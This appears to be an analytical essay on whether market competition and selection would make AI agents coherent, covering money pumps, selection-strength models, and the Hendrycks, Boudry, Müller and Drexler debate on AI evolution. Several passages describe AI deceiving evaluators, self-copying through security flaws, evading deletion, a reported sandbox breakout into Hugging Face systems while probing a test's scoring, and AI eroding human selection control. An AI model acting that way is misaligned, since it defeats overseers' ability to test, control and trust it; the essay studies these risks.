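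The theorem doesn't clearly cover the agent with circular preferences, because Naif has a consistent ranking on any given day, even though her tastes change from one day to the next. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* also mentions a proof that a competitive equilibrium may not exist when preferences over time aren't transitive, and the theorem doesn't apply without one. The price war between the dealers shows why competition might protect such an agent but doesn't prove that it would.

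Even so, the result undermines both arguments that Laibson separates. Incoherent consumers don't go bankrupt in such a market, because nobody can profit from pumping them. And a lack of money pumps doesn't show that consumers are coherent, since, as Laibson and Yariv say, it can't distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones.

Incoherence can still harm an agent in a competitive market, but selection might not act on that harm. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 after trading. She is worse off by her own standards on each of the three days, yet she has six units in total, as before. If survival depends on total wealth, she does as well as someone with consistent preferences.

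### Whether AI agents would get this protection

An earlier version of the theorem has an exception for transaction costs. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, find that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if agents are wrong about their own future behavior. If every trade carried a fee, Naif would pay two fees to end up where she began, while a consumer who foresaw her change of mind wouldn't make either trade.

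AI agents will probably often fall under this exception. Each step takes computing time, and a marketplace may charge commission. An agent whose choices vary from run to run is also unlikely to predict them well. But competition among dealers still limits the damage. If each swap costs the dealers 0.2 cents to process, they will undercut each other until the price is about 0.2 cents, and the circular agent will lose 0.6 cents per cycle instead of three.

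Several exploiters also have to be able to make the same offer. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life. The mistake costs her nothing, because she pays the same price for apples as everyone else. But if she believes that only one farm's apples will save her, that farm can charge her a fortune. An attacker who keeps secret a phrase that makes a particular model reverse its purchases is in the same position as the farm. So is the owner of the only marketplace where an agent is allowed to shop.

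Having many sellers may not help buyers much if they misjudge the offers. According to Laibson's figures, going from ten sellers to a million reduces the markup over cost by only 68 percent when buyers' errors follow a bell curve. An agent that is inconsistent from run to run might make roughly this sort of error, since it could rate the same offer differently each time.

Hidden charges are even harder for competition to eliminate. Laibson describes a printer that sold for $29.99 but would use about $2,400 of ink over four years of regular printing. A rival often gains nothing by warning customers about this, because once they understand the trick, their best move is to buy the cheap product and avoid the expensive extras. A purchasing agent that compares only advertised prices could lose money this way for years, however many sellers there are.

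The theorem also covers only trade, so it doesn't protect an agent that wastes its own computing time, like Omohundro's driver going from city to city. An incoherent agent therefore loses least in an open market with low fees and clear prices. It loses more when one party controls its options or knows of a weakness that others don't. Adding competitors can thus reduce the penalty for incoherence, which is a problem for the conjecture.

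### Why buyers might prefer agents to tools

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, offers a reason other than money pumps to expect goal-directed AI. A tool AI gives answers or recommendations, and a person decides what to do with them. An agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argues that agents will have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for people to approve and carry out each action. Agents should also become better at answering questions, because a system that has learned to choose actions can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to keep calculating.

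This is a good argument that competition would select for persistence on long tasks. A tool that recommends a coffee supplier every morning still needs someone to place the order, while an agent can also do that, chase a late delivery and pay the invoice. The agent saves the office a lot of work, but only if it finishes the job. If it loses track halfway through, someone has to work out what it has already done, which may take longer than ordering the coffee themselves.

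Competition is a much weaker argument for preference coherence. An agent with circular preferences among suppliers could save nearly as much work as a coherent one, and the employee time it saves is worth far more than the three cents a day its circular preferences cost. Buyers choose it over a tool because it gets the coffee delivered, and they may never find out that its preferences are circular.

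Contradictions in an agent's preferences become more expensive as owners give it more money and freedom, so developers have more reason to deal with them. Someone who approves every order will probably notice when the agent returns to a supplier it has just left, but an agent acting alone might repeat the cycle thousands of times before anyone checks. However, developers could stop most of the losses without making the agent's preferences coherent, by setting a spending limit or a rule against changing suppliers twice in a week.

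## Mathematical models of how fast selection removes incoherence

If incoherence makes agents less likely to survive, how quickly it disappears depends on the size of that disadvantage and how often customers and developers choose between agents. A model with two types of agent is enough to estimate how long this takes.

### The simplest model

Suppose a population contains coherent agents with fitness 1 and incoherent agents with fitness 1 − *s*, meaning that an incoherent agent leaves 1 − *s* copies in the next round for every copy a coherent agent leaves. If customers renew 90 of every 100 coherent agents and 89 of every 100 incoherent ones, *s* is about 0.01. If they renew only 45 of every 100 incoherent ones, *s* is 0.5.

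Let *p* be the coherent share of the population, so the odds of the coherent type are *p*/(1 − *p*). Each round shrinks the incoherent side by a factor of 1 − *s*, which multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *s*). After *t* rounds:

odds = starting odds × (1/(1 − *s*))^*t*

For coherent agents to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, their odds have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 divided by −ln(1 − *s*) rounds.

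| | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 914 | 87 | 13 |
| One round a week | 17.5 years | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| One round a month | 76 years | 7 years | 1.1 years |
| One round every 25 years | 22,900 years | 2,200 years | 330 years |

Grace observed that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. With a human generation of roughly 25 years, that would have been more than enough time in this model for selection to remove incoherence, even at *s* = 0.01. So either selection against human incoherence was much weaker than that, or something kept reintroducing the incoherence.

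The change is also hard to see at first. At *s* = 0.01, the share of coherent agents rises only from 1 percent to 2.7 percent in the first 100 rounds.

The value of *s* depends on both how much incoherence wastes and how owners select agents. The agent with circular preferences loses three cents a day, or 0.6 percent of its earnings. If owners renew agents in proportion to what they earn, *s* is 0.006, and the coherent type would take 29 years of weekly rounds to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population. But those three cents could decide which agent is kept if an owner always keeps only the top earner, and *s* is zero if owners never check what their agents earn.

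### Errors that keep coming back

The simplest model assumes that copies of coherent agents are always coherent. But a user might introduce a contradiction when editing a copy's instructions, or the copy might save a misleading note about a supplier.

Suppose a share *u* of the coherent agents' copies turns incoherent each round. If *q* is the incoherent share of the population, average fitness is 1 − *sq*. Selection therefore multiplies the coherent share by 1/(1 − *sq*), and errors multiply it by 1 − *u*. These two effects cancel when *sq* = *u*, so the incoherent share settles at:

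*q* = *u*/*s*

If errors make 2 percent of copies incoherent (*u* = 0.02) and *s* is 0.1, 20 percent of agents stay incoherent however long the competition lasts. If *u* is larger than *s*, the coherent type disappears. That could easily happen when selection is weak. With *s* at 0.01, errors in just over 1 percent of copies would be enough. Developers could prevent this by repairing incoherent agents, but the formula doesn't include repair.

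Errors also affect which kind of coherent design wins. Suppose one design has fitness 1, but 20 percent of its copies break and fail completely. A more error-tolerant design has fitness 0.9, and 2 percent of its copies break. The first leaves 0.8 working copies per round and the second leaves about 0.88, so the second takes over. Harris describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest", in which organisms that tolerate mutations outcompete fitter but more fragile ones, and notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

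### Luck in small populations

In the models so far, shares change exactly as fitness predicts, which is realistic only in a very large population. With five competing lineages (a lineage is a model and the models derived from it), one canceled contract could eliminate the best of them.

The geneticist Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the chance that a new type eventually takes over a whole population, which geneticists call fixation. For *N* lineages, one of them coherent with an advantage of *s*, his result becomes:

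chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

(Kimura's version for organisms that carry two copies of each gene has 4*N* instead of 2*N*.) When *s* is zero, every lineage has the same chance, 1/*N*.

| Number of lineages | No advantage | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 18% |

With five lineages, a 1 percent advantage barely changes the chance of takeover. The formula assumes a large population, so the figures for five are approximate, but an error of a percentage point wouldn't make the advantage any easier to notice. With 10,000 lineages, the same advantage makes takeover about 200 times as likely as it would be by luck alone, yet a single newcomer still fails 98 times out of 100. If 100 of the 10,000 lineages start out coherent, a coherent lineage will take over about 86 percent of the time.

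*N* is the number of lineages that survive or disappear independently. A million running copies of one model may all disappear on the day its developer retires it. How much luck matters therefore depends on the number of separate lineages in the industry, which can be far smaller than the number of agents in use.

Kimura also let the advantage vary from round to round. Coherence might help agents with one year's tasks and slow them on the next year's. In one of his examples, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance. If the average is 0.01, *s* typically swings by about 0.32 in either direction. A type that begins as 1 percent of a very large population then has only about a 3 percent chance of taking over, whereas it would be almost certain to do so with a constant advantage of 0.01.

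### The Price equation

These models each assume something specific about fitness and copying. The Price equation, the work of the population geneticist George Price, holds for any trait and any pattern of copying. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that a member of the population has, such as a score for run-to-run consistency, and let *f* be its fitness. Then:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/average *f*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

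The first term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference. It is also zero if all members have the same amount of the trait, since there is then no variation for selection to act on.

The second term measures how the trait changes during copying or redesign. *z*′ is the average amount of the trait in a member's successors, so *z*′ − *z* is how much they differ from the original. The term averages this difference across all members, giving more weight to those that leave more copies.

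To illustrate the terms with the two-type model, let *z* be 1 for coherent agents and 0 for incoherent ones, with *s* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.02. When half the agents are coherent, selection adds 2.6 percentage points to the coherent share in one round and errors subtract 1.1, for a net rise of 1.6 points (the figures are rounded). When 80 percent are coherent, selection adds 1.6 points and errors subtract 1.6, so the incoherent share settles at 20 percent.

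The equation also separates two of the ways competition can lead to coherence. The first term measures the effect of eliminating incoherent systems, and the second measures the effect of designers making each new version more coherent than the last. Designers can raise average coherence this way even if customers treat all systems alike. Knowing only that newer systems are more coherent isn't enough to tell which term was responsible.

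A positive first term also doesn't prove that coherence caused the success. If the more coherent models happen to be cheaper, customers who care only about price will spread coherence by accident.

If the trait is fitness itself, the first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. If copying is also perfect, the second term is zero, so average fitness can never fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris's model starts from the fact that AI development violates the theorem's main assumption.

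### Harris's model of self-designing AI

DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so biologists can often treat evolution as wandering among a fixed set of genotypes and settling into a stable mix. Harris argues that AI systems that design their own successors would behave differently. One redesign could change almost everything, and the number of programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so evolution would practically never return to a program it had left. He therefore arranges the possible programs on a tree that branches forever:

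1. The population starts with a single program at the root.
2. Each program proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on its own code. People don't control this step.
3. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. This allocation is the program's fitness.
4. The successors then propose successors of their own. The population moves one level along the tree each generation and never goes back.

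In this model, a program's own fitness isn't a good guide to its long-run success, so Harris uses the lineage exponent. This is the long-run average factor by which the program's descendants multiply per generation, calculated as the geometric mean of their average fitness, taken across all future generations.

Suppose program X has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1.1. Program Y has fitness 1, and its descendants have fitness 1.2. X's lineage is three times as large after one generation, but Y's overtakes it 13 generations later and eventually makes up almost the whole population. A highly coherent system that designs mediocre successors could lose in the same way to an erratic system that designs good ones.

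A program's descendants can have the same exponent as the program or a lower one, but not a higher one, because the program's lineage includes theirs. If every lineage has a definite exponent, a branch whose exponent has dropped below the root's may do well for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

### When fitness rises and when it falls

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness increase. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program has exactly one possible successor and each successor is less fit than its predecessor. All the programs in a generation are identical, so the Price equation's selection term is zero, while its redesign term is negative in every generation. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design worse versions of itself, but notes that a temporary drop in fitness might be necessary for later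 success.

He then looks for conditions that rule out such a decline. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness then can't fall below η*f*\*, where *f*\* is the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness may go up and down forever.

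The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest reachable level, and nearly all programs end up close to it.

The proof relies on the locked copies. Suppose the fitness limit is 2 and some program reaches 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 every generation from then on, even if all its other successors are useless. Programs outside the fittest locked lines can't keep up, because those with low fitness grow more slowly and those with high fitness keep adding to the locked lines.

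The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without it, a new program can be so successful that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors can have zero fitness. If such successful programs keep appearing, programs with zero fitness can remain a large share of the population.

Developers can get close to η-locking by saving a model's files and continuing to run the model. But a locked copy must also keep the same fitness forever, which is harder to guarantee. An agent that bought coffee perfectly last year may be much less useful once suppliers change how they take orders.

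Even when fitness rises to its maximum, coherence rises with it only if the fittest reachable programs are coherent. Harris doesn't model coherence, but his analysis of deception shows how selection can act on two traits at once. In his model, each program has a capability and a strategy for deceiving its human evaluators. Programs inherit the two separately, and fitness is the sum of their contributions. Under η-locking with limited fitness, both contributions reach their maximum. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 3, the maximum fitness is 13, and a program can reach it only by maximizing both contributions.

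The same mathematics would apply to real coherence and to the appearance of coherence if both contributed to fitness in this way. A system that gives a tidy account of its reasons might win over evaluators even if its choices don't fit together. If evaluators can see only that account, real coherence does not increase fitness, and the model does not predict that it will spread. Harris tentatively suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which systems reproduce. This would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, although programs could still evolve ways to get high test scores without doing what the testers wanted.

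The model leaves out a lot, as Harris says. AI systems in it don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't adjust how they design successors to suit the rest of the population. Lineages can't merge or borrow each other's code, whereas real developers reuse code and data. The main theorem concerns what happens after unlimited time, so it doesn't establish whether reaching high fitness would take ten generations or ten million.

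### Markets that select for accurate beliefs

Economists have studied for decades whether markets remove irrational participants. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that natural selection supports the assumption that firms maximize profits. Alchian had made a weaker claim, that firms only need to do better than their actual competitors to survive. The idea that markets favor rational firms and well-informed investors is now called the market selection hypothesis.

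*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) is the best-known test of the idea for investors. It models markets in which traders with different beliefs trade with one another indefinitely. If markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, survival depends only on how accurate traders' beliefs are and how patient they are. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk.

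*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) illustrates this with a simple case. Each week one of two events happens, and traders split their savings between bets on the two in proportion to how likely they think each is. Say a coffee shipment is equally likely to be on time or late. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being on time. When it is on time, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, so it falls. When it is late, the factor is 0.5/0.4, so her relative wealth rises by more than it falls in an on-time week.

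On average, her wealth relative to Bob's grows by about 2 percent a week. If she starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, she will typically have 99 percent after about 450 weeks, though luck could easily change this by 200 weeks either way. The model gives a selection strength of about 0.02 for Bob's mistake, whereas the two-type model had to assume a value.

Patience can reverse the outcome. Each trader has a survival index, which is the logarithm of her discount factor (the weight she gives next week relative to this one) minus a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. Traders without the highest index eventually lose everything. In this example, traders save a share of their wealth equal to their discount factor. If Ann saves 95 percent each week and Bob saves 98 percent, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041, so Bob ends up with all the wealth and the market price permanently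 reflects his mistake.

### When markets fail to select

If markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out even when they are as patient as everyone else. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists push up the price of an asset. Traders with accurate beliefs sensibly respond by spending more now and saving less, but saving so little drives them out of the market. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that traders who are both mistaken and impatient can survive in such markets and affect prices. They explain that people with accurate beliefs can take money from people with wrong ones only if they can bet on what they disagree about.

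AI agents often work where rivals cannot bet against their mistakes. A purchasing agent that wrongly thinks a supplier is unreliable avoids it, and no rival profits directly from the mistake. The mistake hurts the agent only if the other suppliers are worse and the agent's owner notices.

A very large number of traders can also weaken selection. In the draft *Market Selection in Large Economies*, Massari (2014) compares traders who learn from experience with a crowd of stubborn traders whose fixed beliefs together cover every possibility. If all traders are fairly tolerant of risk, the learners vanish as a group. Most of the stubborn traders think prices are wrong, so they save more to bet against them, and some happen to be almost exactly right. Prices still end up accurate, but the survivors were lucky, like Alchian's travelers who chose the road with gasoline. An industry could likewise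 perform well even if few of its surviving systems had a good way of making decisions.

These results concern traders' beliefs and patience, not the coherence of their preferences. Every trader in Blume and Easley's 2006 model maximizes expected utility and therefore has coherent preferences from the start, so the model can't show that markets remove agents with incoherent preferences.

Earlier research did let other decision rules compete, and the results are less favorable to the conjecture. Blume and Easley report that the market favors whichever rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest, and that some rational rules don't do this. Traders who follow them can lose out to traders whose rules aren't rational.

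For example, suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any share of its money at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of winning each bet. An agent that wants the highest expected wealth has perfectly coherent preferences and should bet everything each time, but it then has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten bets. Another agent bets 10 percent of its money on some days and 30 percent on others, for no reason, and its money grows by about 1.5 percent per bet in the long run. Selection would favor this inconsistent agent over the coherent one, although an agent that always bet 20 percent would do better than both.

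Blume and Easley cite a similar result for firms from Dutta and Radner (1999), who found that the policies that maximize a firm's expected profits don't maximize its chance of surviving. The profit-maximizing firm pays out money to its owners once its reserves reach a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

### Estimating selection strength

None of these models supplies a measured value of *s* for incoherence in AI systems. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare otherwise similar agents that differ in coherence and record how often customers renew or copy each kind. The researcher would need separate estimates for preference coherence, run-to-run consistency and long-task persistence. An agent that abandons jobs halfway probably loses customers quickly, whereas circular preferences might cost an agent almost nothing in the kind of open market Laibson and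 Yariv analyzed.

Weak selection would be hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 15,000 agents of each kind to distinguish a 90 percent renewal rate from an 89 percent one, but only about 240 of each to distinguish 90 percent from 81 percent. A fairly small study could therefore show whether *s* is as high as 0.1. It would probably miss an *s* of 0.01, which could still transform a large population within a few years if owners replaced their agents every day.

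## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

The formulas for selection give the same result whether or not people do the choosing. If coherent agents have a selective advantage of 0.1, they spread at the same rate whether customers prefer them or incoherent agents break down on their own. But the way selection happens affects which traits have an advantage. For example, wolves and sheepdogs share an ancestor, but after many generations of natural selection in wolves and breeding in sheepdogs, only sheepdogs can safely be left with sheep.

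Since 2023, several researchers have debated whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding. Most of the debate is about whether AI will become selfish. Selfishness and coherence are different traits, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

### Hendrycks's case for natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

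Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions because companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI systems to different jobs, developers will reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch, and people will copy what works. He compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working in it, and Microsoft switched to a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome.

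These conditions only guarantee that some selection takes place. They hold even if a trait's advantage is only 0.1 percent per round of selection. With weekly rounds, such a trait would need more than 170 years to grow from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent. Hendrycks says the strength of selection depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their owners compete. He finds strong selection plausible but doesn't estimate it.

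By selfishness he means behavior that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. Such behavior doesn't require any intention. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If its owner does better as a result, other companies will copy it.

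People decide which AI systems to build, so one objection is that the selection is artificial. Hendrycks replies that competition constrains their decisions. A company that picks a riskier model to keep rivals from overtaking it hasn't made a free choice, and he thinks nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection for this reason. If one developer removes selfish traits and its product becomes less competitive, another can leave them in. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against its traits.

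Hendrycks's argument has mixed implications for coherence. He expects people to copy the systems that achieve their goals most efficiently with little human help, which would favor goal-directed behavior and persistence on long tasks. But he doesn't expect extreme maximizers to win, because an AI that cared only about making paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment, would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

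He also points out that an agent can spread its information by giving up power to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for similar agents. Selection could then produce a lineage that acts as if it had a single aim, although no agent in it consistently pursues its own interests.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they consider these conditions minimal, because a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several dimensions. Empires are a marginal case, since they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they reproduce but their copies don't vary.

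| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional random errors | Can be exact, so designers may have to supply the variation |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Can include complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from competitors, through shared ideas and code |
| Foresight | None | Engineers partly predict the effects of a change and choose what to keep |

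Another dimension is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. A model that spreads because its owner bundles it with popular office software would score low on this dimension.

Boudry and Friederich think foresight matters most, and that it matters more in choosing which variants to keep than in guiding which ones appear. For example, a breeder who waits for random mutations can still get tame animals by letting only the tamest ones breed.

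They therefore compare AI development to domestication, which they define by human control over reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute this definition of domestication in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, arguing that domestic species arose from a greater variety of interactions than the idea of human control allows.

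Even so, the comparison exposes a weakness in Hendrycks's argument. Boudry and Friederich say he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will undergo it, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection usually produces. Dog breeding also fits the broad definition, but it produced many meek and obedient breeds because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

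Boudry and Friederich add that competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. But passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas the buyer of an AI agent may never learn about the harm it does to other people. Boudry and Friederich also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible.

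Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for survival over many generations, the systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral" and see no compelling reason to expect it from market competition alone.

Domestication weakens the prediction that AI systems will become selfish much more than the prediction that they will become coherent. Breeders want to remove selfishness, but they often want persistence. A farmer can't use a sheepdog that forgets the flock after ten minutes, and office staff want their coffee-buying agent to finish the order. Breeding could therefore produce consistent, persistent agents that have no interest in their own survival. It would be less likely to remove circular preferences, because owners may never notice them.

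### Breeder and ecosystem selection

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem selection, in which systems spread without that control. They expect ecosystem selection to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, as it has in experiments with digital organisms.

They also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because a developer that repeatedly chooses the best-performing AI could weaken its own control. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as how much milk a cow gives. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions.

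Boudry replied in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that becoming more capable doesn't make an AI system want to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that one kind of ability can grow safely, but a chess program can't act outside the game. An agent with email and a bank account has many more ways to use its abilities against its owner.

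Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. When developers publish a model's files, anyone can copy and change the model. Even if the developer selected for obedience, a platform may then select for engagement and an attacker for usefulness in attacks. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, so dogs didn't all become one type. He thinks a similar diversity would make AI less likely to become uniformly selfish.

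But breeders who disagree about most things can still share some preferences. A bank, a hospital and a criminal gang want different things from an agent, but all three want it to finish the job. Having many breeders could therefore prevent AI systems from converging on a single set of goals while still making most of them more persistent.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. He is right that this is breeder selection, although the language model writes the changes and people don't direct each one.

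Another problem is that partial control over copying can select for agents that evade it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such control to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive. Suppose one in every thousand unauthorized copies of an agent can hide from the software that deletes them, and each sweep removes 99 percent of the rest. The copies that can hide will make up 9 percent of the survivors after one sweep and 91 percent after two.

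Ecosystem selection favors systems that evade deletion, and a system may not need coherent preferences to do that. According to the press release, the rabies virus manipulates its hosts although it is far simpler than they are. A computer program could likewise spread by exploiting one common security flaw, without planning or adjusting to new circumstances. So even this kind of selection, which both sides consider dangerous, could favor simple self-copying programs over unified agents.

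### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry then published a shorter version of his essay as a commentary in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but said that Müller and colleagues overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

Their reply defends the claim that human-controlled breeding can fail. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behavior because they can't work out how the systems work inside. Such tests easily miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail disastrously about 100 times a day.

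Selection for coherence has the same limitation, because testers can reward an agent for behaving consistently only on the tasks they try, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Two agents with identical test results could also have different goals that call for the same behavior during the test.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this behavior, but argue that the behavior makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Selection would also require the copies to vary.

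In a response titled *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will have to judge AI by its behavior, but notes that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. However, a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, so it can affect many more people than a fault in one dog, which usually affects one household.

Boudry's response also addresses coherence more directly than anything else in the dispute. He distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved animals have drives that persist across situations and go together with a sense of self and an urge to survive. AI systems have narrow targets that depend on context, and they do nothing unless prompted. Boudry thinks many predictions of AI takeover wrongly assume that each system's goals are coherent enough to make it a unitary agent. He says evolution in the wild could produce such agents, but only after millions of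 rounds of selection.

This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems have animal drives, but it groups several traits together because they occur together in animals. An agent could pursue an assigned goal consistently for weeks without any urge to survive. Competition for customers could favor that kind of agent, and would need far fewer than a million rounds to do so if customers selected strongly.

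A commenter on Boudry's essay brought up a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Their efforts therefore seem to have come from the test and not from a drive to survive. The incident still shows that a narrow target can lead to goal-directed behavior that nobody authorized.

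Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem selection useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing how capable a whole AI deployment is of evolving, including the software around the model. For example, a company might choose which agents to release but let those agents rewrite their own instructions, so one deployment could involve both kinds of selection.

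### Training for performance and selection for survival

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that the comparison with evolution fails at an earlier stage. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he says that AI development selects for usefulness and not for a system's own survival:

- Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors on training tasks.
- Researchers keep network designs that learn efficiently and training methods that reliably produce useful systems.
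- They choose training data that leads to the behavior they want.

None of these steps rewards a model for continuing to exist. An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so every animal alive today descends from ones that survived long enough to reproduce. A model doesn't need to protect itself because its developer can save its files and start it again at any time.

Training also works differently from selection among competitors. An organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations, whereas each adjustment to a model builds on earlier ones, including those that left the model useless at the time. In the Price equation, these adjustments belong in the term for redesign, not the term for selection.

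Drexler also questions whether there is a single agent that could become coherent. Many products combine several models, starting each when needed and shutting it down when it finishes. A coffee-buying service might use one model to read emails, another to compare prices and a third to check the order. The service could behave consistently for years even if none of its models ran for more than a minute.

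Drexler allows that goal-directed behavior could appear. Language models can learn it by imitating the people whose writing they train on, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, can also produce it. But he regards such behaviors as learned patterns that developers can change. He notes that a system trained to win a game has no reason to want to play often.

This implies that training will favor run-to-run consistency and persistence on long tasks if they improve performance on the training tasks. It gives no such reason to expect self-preservation. However, Hendrycks notes that a system may spread because it only appears useful, and in Harris's model, deceiving evaluators raises a program's fitness if the deception affects which programs the evaluators keep.

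Drexler thinks that those who say capable AI must become dangerously autonomous have to show this for every design, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. This is a fair reply to claims of inevitability, but it doesn't settle what competition would favor, because a safe design can exist and still lose customers to a more autonomous one. In the arrangement Drexler prefers, AI systems propose plans, people choose among them, and other AI systems carry out limited tasks. This arrangement would have to compete with agents that don't wait for approval, and Branwen expects those agents to have an economic advantage.

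### How much control people still have

All sides agree that much depends on whether people control which systems get copied. The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the bottleneck by June 2026 because Claude was producing code faster than Anthropic's staff could easily review it.

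In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The post acknowledges that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Those models could share blind spots with the systems they were judging, so an outside check would make the figure more reliable.

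Even if the figure is accurate, it measures who leads the research, not who decides which models to train, release or retire. Claude could lead all the work on a new model while a person still decided whether to release it. The rise from 1 to 26 percent therefore suggests that AI is supplying more of the variation, but it doesn't show that people have stopped selecting. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI keeps making development more efficient and humans keep control of its direction.

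Human control over selection could weaken without anyone formally giving it up. Suppose Claude proposes 1,000 changes to a training program, and human reviewers have time to examine only 50. If they use Claude's ranking to choose which 50, Claude has done most of the selecting, even though a person approves every change adopted. An index of who leads the research wouldn't show this.

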